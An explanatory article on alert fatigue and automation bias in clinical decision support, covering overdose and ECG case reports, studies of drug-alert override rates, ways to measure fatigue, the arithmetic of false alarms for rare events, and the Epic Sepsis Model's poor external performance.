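# Warnings and alerts in clinical decision support: alert fatigue and automation complacency

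## What are alert fatigue and automation complacency?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient. Much of it works through alerts, which are messages the software sends without being asked, for instance when a doctor orders a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. Many systems also offer predictions and diagnoses. Clinicians who use this software can make the mistake of dismissing a correct message or following incorrect advice. Writers on patient safety usually attribute the first mistake to alert fatigue and the second to automation bias or automation complacency.

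*Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (Baysari, 2013) describes a 33-year-old man with epilepsy who went home from hospital with a prescription for phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, at 500 mg three times a day instead of the planned once a day. The ordering software filled in "three times daily" by default, and the resident (a doctor in training), who did not know the system well, failed to notice. The software also triggered an alert whenever a phenytoin dose was far above normal, but the resident overrode it, which means dismissing the alert or going ahead despite it. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode a dosing alert too, and the community pharmacy supplied the drug without questioning the dose. After two days the man had trouble walking, and his mother contacted the doctors. The harm was temporary, and the hospital changed its default to once daily. The resident accepted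 a wrong default and then dismissed a correct alert, so the case involved both too much trust in the computer and too little.

The diagnostic case comes from Swedish primary care. Electrocardiogram (ECG) machines trace the heart's electrical activity, and many print a suggested diagnosis beside the tracing. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports that the software labelled some tracings as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two heart rhythm disorders that raise the risk of stroke, in patients who had neither. The doctors corrected many of these readings but not all, and some patients then received anticoagulants, which prevent clots but increase the risk of bleeding, for a disorder they did not have. The evidence comes from patient records, which don't show whether a doctor studied the tracing and agreed with the label or accepted it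 without checking the tracing.

### Fixed rules and learned models

The phenytoin alert came from a fixed rule. Someone specified a condition in advance, such as a dose above a certain limit, two drugs that interact, an allergy on file or an overdue vaccination, and the software displays a message whenever an order or a record meets it. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, note that such rules behave predictably and that staff can edit them by hand, for example after a new drug safety notice. The rules are also applied literally, so one that warns about drugs in pregnancy will fire for every woman in the hospital unless it also checks whether she is pregnant.

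The other kind of software learns from past cases instead of applying a condition that someone wrote. Developers run a program on many cases with known outcomes, and the program adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. For a new patient, it produces a label or a probability. Challen and colleagues give two examples: predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from observations and test results, and recognizing cancer in photographs of skin. If the output is a probability, someone still has to choose the level that triggers an alert. Such models can pick up patterns too intricate for a written rule, but a clinician often cannot tell why a model produced a given output. The models are also slow to adapt to a sudden change in practice, because there are no past cases yet to retrain them on. Language models such as ChatGPT belong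 to this family. They learn from text and answer almost any question in fluent prose.

The same device may contain either kind. ECG software has existed since the 1950s, and *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* describes current methods as ranging from rules to deep learning, the many-layered models used in most modern image recognition. One manufacturer's algorithm is about 40 years old, according to *12-lead electrocardiograms (ECGs) in ambulance services*, a 2025 report from England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). A paramedic with the printout may not know which kind produced it.

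### Alerts about the patient and warnings about the system

Most alerts are about the patient or the order, such as a warning that a dose is too high or that the patient may have sepsis. A reliability warning, by contrast, means that the system's own advice may be wrong in this case.

A teaching case collected by McLaren (2022) shows the difference between an alert about a patient and a warning that a measurement may be unreliable. An 80-year-old had two ECGs, thirty seconds apart, after a fall that nobody saw. The software measured the corrected QT interval, roughly the time the heart muscle takes to contract and reset, at 616 milliseconds on one tracing and 493 on the other. If the higher figure is correct, the patient needs immediate treatment to prevent a dangerous heart rhythm. The right response to an alert about a dangerously long interval would be to treat the patient, while the right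 response to a warning that the two measurements disagree would be to measure the tracing by hand.

Designers can have the system issue such a warning when the patient is unlike those in the training data, when an input is missing or garbled, or when the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to rival answers. The system can also withhold its prediction in these cases, which Challen and colleagues recommend as part of a wider safety framework. Any of these messages can be interruptive, meaning that the clinician must answer or close it before continuing, or it can appear at the edge of the screen without interrupting work.

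### Fatigue, bias and complacency

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' response to alerts, which observers attribute to too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Observing the decline is much easier than explaining it. Doctors override most drug alerts in some systems, but Baysari points out that they are often right to do so, since an alert can correctly follow its rule and still be clinically irrelevant. Fatigue becomes dangerous when clinicians also start to override alerts that matter. *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls the result paradoxical, because alerts meant to make patients safer end up raising the chance of harm.

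In a few cases, we know something of what the clinician was thinking. In 2013, a 16-year-old in hospital received 38.5 antibiotic tablets instead of one, after a default setting changed the dose in an order from milligrams to milligrams per kilogram. An overdose alert appeared, but the admitting doctor had a long list of tasks and other sick children waiting, and she took it for "yet another annoying one", according to EyeWorld's report of physician Robert Wachter's account. A nurse gave the boy the tablets. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived, The World (2016) reported.

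Other cases are harder to classify because an order may look the same in a computer log whether staff read and rejected a warning or never noticed it. At a Massachusetts hospital, a nurse ordered and a pharmacist approved a painkiller for a patient with a life-threatening allergy to it. According to Healthcare Dive, neither noticed the warning box on the screen. Repeated alerts can also wear down attention to a single patient. HealthExec's *Study examines negative consequences of EHR alert fatigue* describes a two-year-old in intensive care with a recorded allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics, for whom staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts in a month. The alerts were not based on good evidence, and the child suffered complications.

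Automation bias means accepting automated advice in place of one's own search for evidence. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) use the standard wording from aviation research, which describes the automated cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe it as the mistaken assumption that the system is running smoothly. Complacency tends to grow with workload and time pressure, and the usual explanation is that busy people shift their attention to whatever seems to need it more.

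Automation bias and complacency overlap, but they differ in what the clinician neglects. In automation bias, it is the evidence behind a particular decision, as when a doctor sees "atrial fibrillation" on the printout and does not examine the tracing. In complacency, it is supervision over time, as when a radiologist gradually stops comparing the software's marks with the image because the marks have been right for months. Complacency in this sense develops only after the software has a track record, whereas someone who believes computers are generally accurate can show automation bias on the first morning with a new program. Not every author separates the terms this way. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* extends complacency to people who have lost track of what the automation is doing and whose skills have weakened by the time they must take over again.

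Alert fatigue and complacency both come from experience, although they look like opposites. Clinicians who have seen many pointless alerts expect the next one to be pointless, while those who have repeatedly seen correct readings come to expect more of them. Neither expectation is foolish. Janhonen and colleagues observe that people generally find it worthwhile to adopt a shortcut that saves effort and gives the right answer most of the time. The shortcut causes harm in the exceptional case when it gives the wrong answer, and urging clinicians to be vigilant is unlikely to do much about a habit that works on most days.

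### Omission, commission and the four combinations

Relying on a decision support system can lead to two kinds of error. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, and an error of commission is acting on the system's wrong advice. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing examples, a doctor makes an error of omission by overlooking a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared, and an error of commission by withholding a safe and necessary medicine because of a false alert. Advice from language models can also lead to errors of commission. *Black Box Warning* describes a possible case in which a doctor follows such advice and starts HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection.

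Omission errors are harder to establish afterwards. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog reports on a patient whose ambulance ECG showed a heart attack that was resolving by the time he reached hospital. The software had labelled the tracing a normal variant, and the ambulance crew missed the heart attack. The physician who wrote up the case says he is not sure why they did not see it. The reassuring label may have contributed, but the crew might also have missed the heart attack without any software.

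Advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow it or not, which gives four combinations. In the table, silence from a system that is supposed to detect a problem counts as advice that the problem is absent, so omission and commission errors are both forms of overreliance.

| | The clinician follows the advice | The clinician does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: a doctor corrects an overdose after an alert | Underreliance: a doctor overrides a correct overdose alert |
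| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance: a doctor treats a rhythm disorder that the software reported by mistake | Appropriate rejection: a doctor prescribes a safe drug despite a false alert |

A count of overrides alone is a poor measure of safety because it combines justified dismissals with dangerous ones, as the right-hand column shows. Underreliance can also have causes other than alert fatigue. HSSIB describes a 29-year-old woman with chest pain whose ECG machine indicated a probable heart attack. Two experienced ambulance staff, reassured by her age and how well she looked, read the tracing as normal and told her so. She decided not to go to hospital and died later that day. Nothing in the account suggests that too many alerts contributed. The case of a second patient, aged 85, is closer to alert fatigue. Her crew saw the machine's abnormal finding but discounted it because they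 had seen inaccurate readings before, from causes such as patient movement. She also died the same day, of a heart attack.

It can be unclear whether a clinician has followed a machine's advice. *Thomas Gibson*, a coroner's report (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), describes an ECG that a machine reported as abnormal. A junior doctor judged the heart rhythm normal. A more senior doctor recognised the abnormality but saw no need for immediate action, and the patient went home, just as if the doctor had rejected the finding.

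The table's rows are not always clear-cut either, because advice can be sound in general and wrong for a particular patient. Ha and Kelley (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report on a 69-year-old with clots in the veins of both legs and severe bleeding around a broken hip. His surgeons asked ChatGPT how likely a clot was to reach the lungs in a patient already on anticoagulants, and they relied on the answer when they decided against a filter in the large vein that leads to the heart. The answer was based on studies of patients on full treatment doses, but this man was on a much lower preventive dose, which the surgeons had not mentioned in their question. Specialists in internal medicine noticed the mismatch. They also decided against a filter, but for different reasons, so a review of the final decision alone would have found nothing wrong.

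### Why a warning may not help

The obvious way to reduce alert fatigue is to send fewer alerts. A reliability warning is meant to reduce complacency by giving clinicians a reason to look again, but it adds another alert. It takes time to read and competes with other alerts for attention, and if it is usually unfounded, clinicians may learn to dismiss it too. Janhonen and colleagues make the related point that disruptive alerts and verification tasks that feel like rubber-stamping can tire the people whom automation was supposed to relieve.

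Ambulance ECG software, for example, takes the patient's age and sex into account. If the crew enters neither, it uses the settings for a man of 45 or 50, which can make the reading wrong. (The machine used on the 85-year-old woman had applied the profile of a man over 40.) Some models prompt for the missing details, but crews told HSSIB that they could skip the prompt by pressing a button. A prompt they could not skip would probably get more answers, but it would also take up time with a patient who may be having a heart attack.

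Very rare warnings are also risky, because a clinician who knows that a system flags its doubtful outputs has some grounds for checking the unflagged ones less, and will then tend to miss any error the system fails to flag. The warning is itself advice that may be right or wrong and that the clinician may or may not follow, so all four combinations arise again. Withholding the prediction removes the wrong advice but also leaves the clinician without help, possibly in the cases where help would be most welcome. For ambulance crews, those cases are borderline heart attacks, where HSSIB found that the software is least accurate.

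## How often do clinicians dismiss alerts, and does that show fatigue?

Most research on alert fatigue starts from the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, which is easy to collect because computer logs record it automatically. The best-studied alerts concern drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and estimated a pooled average override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. As of March 2026, the review was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, so its figures may change.

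An earlier review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), pooled 16 articles and found a higher override rate of 90%, with an interval from 85% to 95%. The two reviews chose different sets of studies, and the result depends heavily on which hospitals and software are included, so the lower figure in the later review isn't evidence that clinicians have become more attentive. In the 2024 review, nearly all of the variation between studies came from real differences among them rather than chance, so a hospital can't infer much about its own rate from the average.

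Override rates vary just as widely in reviews that cover all types of drug alerts. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found rates between 49% and 96%, according to Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026). *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, found a range of 46.2% to 96.2%.

### Bad alerts, tired clinicians or both

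A high override rate can mean that the alerts are poor, that clinicians have stopped paying attention, or both. In one emergency department, Park and colleagues judged only 28 of 382 alerts over ten months to be clinically appropriate. Pharmaceutical Press reports that doctors overrode more than 90% of the alerts and that most of their responses were correct. A fully attentive doctor who accepted only those 28 alerts would still have overridden 92.7% of them all.

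Even after unimportant alerts are removed, clinicians can have good reason to override many of those that remain. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts from primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals between 2009 and 2011. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts they still received. The researchers then examined eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) to be appropriate. More than a quarter of the remaining overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, and about a fifth put them at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction that affects the nervous system.

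A rising override rate for allergy alerts does not necessarily show growing fatigue. At two large US academic medical centers, doctors overrode 83.3% of these alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) examined 342,338 opioid alerts from two Boston hospitals over the same decade. Of the recorded reactions, 38.2% were non-immune effects such as stomach upset. A careful doctor will often override an alert based on such a record. If records accumulate side effects entered as allergies, the override rate can rise without doctors becoming less attentive.

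Staff rarely correct these allergy records. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) describes 26,501 overrides in the intensive care units of one hospital. Clinicians could pick a reason from a list, and they chose "Inaccurate warning" for only 268. Reviewers checked the 93 of these that concerned allergies, doses or interactions and agreed with the clinician in 61 cases. One of the plainly wrong alerts flagged an order for potassium chloride in saline because the patient's recorded heparin allergy listed saline as an ingredient. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy records, so the others could trigger the same alert again.

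The number of overrides judged appropriate also depends on the reviewers' criteria. In the same study, reviewers judged none of the 15 interaction overrides appropriate, because their criteria ruled out any override that left the patient at risk of harm from the interaction, however rare that harm. Most of these interactions can lengthen the QT interval, the heart measurement in McLaren's teaching case. The researchers acknowledge that intensive care doctors may have thought continuous monitoring made the risk acceptable. A reviewer who accepted monitoring as a sufficient precaution could have judged some of these overrides appropriate.

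*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports that anywhere from 0% to 95% of interaction overrides were appropriate, with the zero coming from those 15 cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Part of this variation must come from the alerts and the clinicians, but part comes from the reviewers, who usually agree closely within a study but can apply different criteria to different samples across studies. For example, reviewers in the Harvard primary care study judged 68.2% of interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in a study by Nanji and colleagues, though both studies covered outpatient care from 2009 to 2011.

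The reasons clinicians give for dismissing alerts are not enough to establish whether they have alert fatigue. "Will monitor" is among the most common, and reviewers often accept it if the patient's chart supports it. A clinician may enter it because they plan to check the patient's blood tests, or because it is the quickest way to close the alert. O'Sullivan and colleagues concluded that such entries provide little information about fatigue.

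There is even less evidence on harm, as only five of their 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes. In the 2020 review, five of the 23 studies looked for adverse drug events, and all five found an increase from inappropriate overrides. This is a reason to worry about inappropriate overrides, but it does not show how much good the alerts do overall. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review of literature up to the end of 2024, started from the premise that these alerts' effect on patients was unproven.

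### Measuring fatigue itself

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether it is present. Only one review had any, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Twelve of the 22 reported how many alerts fired, and ten reported override rates. The override rate alone cannot separate fatigue from good judgment. That also requires knowing whether the overrides were appropriate, which only three reviews reported.

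Misjudging why clinicians override alerts can lead to the wrong remedy, as Ray and colleagues illustrate with the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues. Clinicians in that study overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts but only 60.2% of interaction alerts, whereas indiscriminate dismissal would have produced similar rates. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the interaction overrides. The clinicians may have underestimated interactions in particular, or the alerts may have presented the danger badly. In that case, showing the severity of an interaction more clearly could help more than removing alerts, and removing them could hide real dangers.

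Ray and colleagues propose to look for a sustained fall in the share of appropriate responses, compared with a baseline period. A response is appropriate if the clinician accepts an alert that warrants a change or overrides one that does not. The fall must be statistically significant and must remain after researchers adjust for other influences on clinicians' responses.

A hypothetical example shows how this differs from counting overrides. Suppose a clinic's doctors receive 200 alerts a month, and reviewers decide that 40 of them call for a change to the order. In the baseline month, the doctors accept 32 of those 40 and rightly override 152 of the other 160. The table compares this month with two possible later ones. In the first, the doctors have begun to dismiss alerts they should accept. In the second, they behave as before, but the hospital has added a rule that produces 200 pointless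 alerts, all of which they override.

| | Baseline | Doctors less attentive | More pointless alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the month | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Accepted, of the 40 that call for a change | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| Overridden, of those that do not | 152 of 160 | 156 of 160 | 352 of 360 |
| Override rate | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Appropriate responses | 92% | 86% | 96% |

The override rate rises from 80% to 90% in both later months. The share of appropriate responses falls to 86% when the doctors are less attentive and rises to 96% when the software is worse. A single month at 86% would not establish fatigue, since new staff or a seasonal rush of patients might explain it. If the share stayed near 86% for six months after accounting for such factors, fatigue would become more plausible.

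The example also shows that a doctor can score well on this measure without reading any alerts. A doctor who dismissed every alert would respond appropriately to 160 of the 200 baseline alerts, or 80%, and to 90% with the extra pointless alerts. It would therefore make sense to report separately how often clinicians accept the alerts that call for a change. In the example, that share drops from 80% to 40% when the doctors are less attentive, a much more noticeable change than the fall in appropriate responses from 92% to 86%.

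The measure also has practical problems. Someone has to judge whether each response was appropriate, and the studies of interaction overrides suggest that these judgments vary considerably. It also needs a baseline from before fatigue set in, because clinicians who were already ignoring most alerts when the counting began might show no further decline. Ray and colleagues describe their proposal as hypothetical and call for tests of whether such declines coincide with overload, distrust or desensitization (a weakening response after repeated exposure).

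### Overload, repetition or poor relevance

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two common explanations for alert fatigue against each other. One is that clinicians are overloaded, receiving more information than they can sort through in the time they have, especially if much of it is useless. The other is that they become desensitized, so an alert works best when it is new and loses its effect as they get used to it. Overload could be reduced by cutting useless alerts or simplifying the work, and desensitization by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

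The data came from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of community health centers in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt that a vaccination is due, and about 326,000 alerts on drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician received 4,227 reminders and 966 drug alerts a year. Clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug alerts.

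Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. The likelihood of acceptance dropped by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who had been accepting 20% would accept about 14%. More than a quarter of reminders were repeats (the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year). Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician had per year.

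These results give some support to the overload explanation. But clinicians who receive more reminders may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as having sicker patients, and adjusting for recorded illnesses removes only part of that difference. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were also considerably more likely to accept reminders, which counts against overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that patients on many drugs account for this, but they could not check. The workload result also calls for caution, because the study used annual visit counts and had no data on whether a clinician was rushed or interrupted when an alert appeared.

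Repetition is hard to separate from poor relevance. Ancker and colleagues used repeated alerts as a proxy for useless ones because nobody could review more than a million alerts by hand. When clinicians overrode the first in a series of repeated drug alerts, they overrode later ones 99.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted the first. The 99.9% figure could reflect a habit of clicking without reading, but it could equally reflect sound decisions, since a doctor who has found that a patient tolerates two drugs together has no reason to reconsider at every renewal.

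To test desensitization, the researchers followed six newly launched reminders for at least six months and tracked the monthly responses of 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one reminder, which was for flu vaccination in patients over 65. The researchers think many of these patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The results are direct evidence against desensitization because they track responses to the same alert over time, but they cover only six reminders. The clinicians were also receiving thousands of other alerts a year, so they may have been desensitized before the new reminders appeared.

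An earlier randomized study, which Ancker and colleagues discuss, did find a decline. Doctors received alerts requesting help with recruiting patients for a clinical trial, and their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors therefore seem to become desensitized to some alerts. But a request to help with research is less pressing than a warning about a dangerous drug, so doctors may tire of it sooner.

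Other evidence on overload is mixed. In a review of interaction alerts for the anticoagulant warfarin, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is more persuasive than a link with overrides in general, because the reviewers had identified which overrides were inappropriate. In a randomized trial of public health messages to clinicians, each extra message per week also cut by 41% the odds that they remembered a message's content, although remembering a message is not the same as acting on an alert. But van der Sijs and colleagues found no relation between the number of alerts and the share overridden when they compared studies, and Bryant and colleagues later found no correlation either.

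A drop in the override rate after a hospital removes alerts doesn't by itself show that staff have recovered from fatigue. After a children's hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. But removing alerts that almost everyone overrides lowers the rate even if nobody reads the remaining ones more carefully. In the invented clinic, switching off the 200 pointless alerts would bring the override rate back from 90% to 80% without any change in the doctors. To show recovery from fatigue, the hospital would need to show that its pharmacists accepted a larger share of the alerts it kept than they had before.

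Few studies follow the same clinicians long enough to settle these questions. In *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025) sorted 67 papers on hospital systems by how long each system had been in use. Nearly half of the results came from the first six months of use. Hardly any of the studies measured the same system more than once, and those that did were not designed to study change. Comparing a new system in one hospital with a ten-year-old system in another cannot show that clinicians grew tired of alerts, because the software and staff also differ.

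The review suggests that clinicians learn about a system as they use it, which can look like fatigue in the logs. Concerns about inaccurate data behind the recommendations rarely appeared until a system had been in use for at least seven months. In studies from the second to the fifth year of use, clinicians often described weighing recommendations against their own judgment and rejecting those that did not fit. A rising override rate could therefore mean that clinicians have learned which alerts to distrust. Newton and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that familiarity helps people recognize a system's limits, though familiarity could also lead them to dismiss a good alert because it resembles a bad one.

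As explanations for overrides, irrelevant alerts and too many alerts at once have better evidence than desensitization to a particular alert. None of these studies shows that a heavy caseload by itself causes clinicians to override alerts, but they measured caseload too crudely to rule it out. Of the targets Ancker and colleagues identified, repeated alerts are the most practical, since a system can stop showing the same alert for the same patient without judging how serious the danger is.

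### What clinicians describe

Interviews can show what a clinician was doing when the log recorded an override. The 2025 review *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care*, by Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, covered nine studies of general practitioners, five of them from the UK and most based on interviews or focus groups. In four of the studies, doctors complained of too many alerts. They disliked having to respond before they could carry on working, and some thought the constant interruptions put patients at risk. They also doubted the alerts' accuracy and felt that the software took too little account of what they knew about the patient. Slow computer systems made matters worse because alerts could arrive too late to be useful.

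The same doctors still wanted alerts. They said that a well-timed alert could prompt a decision in a busy surgery and reassure them that they had not missed anything important. Some wanted more explanation with each alert and clear color coding for risk. Their comments suggest irritation with poor alerts more than indifference to all alerts, which fits the evidence on relevance. But the nine studies date from 2003 to 2021, and doctors who agree to discuss their software may have stronger opinions about it than most.

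Accounts from hospitals include more signs of automatic dismissal. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Some failed to notice alerts, while others recognized them by title or color and closed them without reading further. One called it "so mindless" to identify the type of alert, cancel it and go on to the next. Several said alerts had worried them at first but that the worry had worn off. An error or a change of role could make them attentive again, but the habit of dismissing alerts tended to return.

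This complicates the argument that fatigue should produce similar override rates for every type of alert, because a doctor who cancels alerts by category will have different rates across categories and may still read none of them. A general habit of dismissing alerts may also explain why Ancker and colleagues saw no decline for new reminders, since clinicians with that habit could dismiss a new reminder from its first day. Both explanations are speculative, because 20 volunteers recalling their own behavior cannot show how common the habit is.

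The junior doctors also disagreed about whether a quick dismissal is a sign of fatigue. Many felt they could recognize familiar alerts effectively and did not find this tiring. Others were worn out by the alerts they did read, because working out the right response took so much effort. Some said an alert they closed at once was still useful because it made them think about the problem. A log would record that alert as an override, even if the doctor then checked the patient's dose.

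## Why are most alerts about rare events false?

Many of the alerts that clinicians override are false, and more accurate software may still produce mostly false alerts. When an event is rare, most of the cases a program checks do not involve it, so even a low error rate on those cases can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

Sensitivity is the share of events that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of cases without the event that trigger no alert. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurs. A clinician looking at an alert needs to know its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct.

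The positive predictive value follows from the other quantities. Correct alerts make up a share of all cases equal to the sensitivity times the base rate. False alerts come from the uneventful cases, so their share is (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

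### A reliability warning in 1,000 cases

Suppose a program suggests diagnoses for 1,000 patients and is wrong for 50 of them. A detector attaches a reliability warning to any suggestion it classifies as wrong. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, it flags 40 of the 50 wrong suggestions and 95 of the 950 right ones. Of the 135 flagged suggestions, 40 (about 30%) are wrong.

These flags are useful even though most of them are false. The advice is wrong in 30% of flagged cases, compared with 5% of all cases and 1.2% of unflagged cases (10 of 865). A clinician who checked only the flagged cases would look at 135 patients instead of 1,000 and could still find four-fifths of the errors.

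Greater sensitivity would only slightly increase the share of flags that identify real errors. If the detector caught all 50 errors, they would account for 50 of its 145 flags, or 34%. Greater specificity would help much more. At 98% specificity, the detector would flag only 19 correct suggestions, and 40 of its 59 flags (68%) would identify real errors. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* gives a similar example of an alcohol breath test, where raising the false-positive rate from zero to 10% cuts the positive predictive value from 100% to 50%.

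For very rare events, even an extremely specific test produces mostly false alarms. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* calculated that a test with 99.99% specificity would raise 1,390 false alarms a year. If there were about one attack a year, it would identify about four infected donations.

Designers can usually raise specificity by requiring a higher score before the detector issues a warning, but the detector then misses more errors. If a stricter cutoff raised specificity to 98% but lowered sensitivity to 40%, the detector would issue 39 flags, about half of them correct, and miss 30 of the 50 errors. Designers would need a better detector to reach 98% specificity and still catch 40 errors.

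The detector's positive predictive value also falls when the diagnostic program improves. In the table, sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%, and only how often the program is wrong changes.

| Wrong suggestions in 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are correct | Errors among unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 240 | 160 (67%) | 40 of 760 (5.3%) |
| 50 | 135 | 40 (30%) | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |
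| 10 | 107 | 8 (7%) | 2 of 893 (0.2%) |

If a hospital replaced a program that makes 50 errors per 1,000 suggestions with one that makes 10, staff would have far fewer errors to find but almost as many warnings to read. Most warnings are false alarms about correct suggestions, and the better program makes slightly more correct suggestions. To bring the share of correct flags back to about 30%, the developers would have to cut the detector's false-positive rate from 10% to 2%. The better program's share of correct flags may be even lower than the table shows, because its remaining errors could be subtler and harder to detect.

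### When a warning is worth a check

Whether a positive predictive value of 30% is good enough depends on the burden of checking a case, C, and the benefit of catching an error, B. If the advice has a probability p of being wrong, a check has an expected benefit of p × B, while its burden is C whether or not there is an error. The check is worthwhile if p × B is greater than C, so the system should warn when p exceeds C/B.

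If catching one error justifies ten checks, the threshold for checking a case is a 10% chance of error. In the 1,000-case example, the 135 flagged cases include 40 errors. Catching them would justify 400 checks, so checking all 135 cases is worthwhile, although 95 of the checks would find nothing. If catching an error justifies only two checks, the threshold rises to 50%. Catching the 40 errors would then justify only 80 checks, fewer than the 135 required. With 98% specificity, the detector would flag only 59 cases, and checking them all would be worthwhile.

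The rule applies to each case separately. If 30% of a batch of flags are correct, the batch may include some cases with a 60% chance of error and others with a 5% chance. With a threshold of 10%, the system should drop the flags on the 5% cases.

This calculation assumes that the clinician makes the check and that the check reveals the error. If clinicians recognize only half of the errors they check, the expected benefit halves and the threshold doubles. A warning about something the clinician has already noticed has no benefit. C also leaves out any effect on later alerts. If a false warning makes clinicians less likely to respond to the next one, C should include that harm as well as the time spent reading, and the threshold should be higher.

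Designers often choose low thresholds for alerts. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alarms in safety-related workplaces to a "fail-safe approach", in which designers try to miss as few critical events as possible. This makes sense when a missed event is catastrophic and checking an alarm takes little effort. It is harder to defend when the same person must respond to many alarms a day, because each designer may consider only the effort of responding to one of them.

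### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model illustrates these problems. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above the hospital's chosen threshold can trigger an alert. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems.

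In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on more than 38,000 hospitalizations at their own hospital. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis but generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients, Patient Safety Solutions reports. Even with only one alert per patient, clinicians would have needed to evaluate 15 patients to find one who developed sepsis. If they had re-evaluated patients at every high score, they would have needed to evaluate 109 to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

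Epic objected to the study's threshold, saying that a higher one, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold might have made the alerts more believable, but it could not have caught the two-thirds of sepsis cases that the model already missed.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's definition relied on billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise, though he said its analysis was not wrong. The definition determines which patients count as having sepsis, so it affects both the base rate and which alerts are correct.

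Later results from other hospitals were also poor. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a total of 922,754 patients or encounters and found an area under the curve of 0.65, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The original model therefore gave false alerts partly because sepsis is rare and partly because the model was poor at recognizing it.

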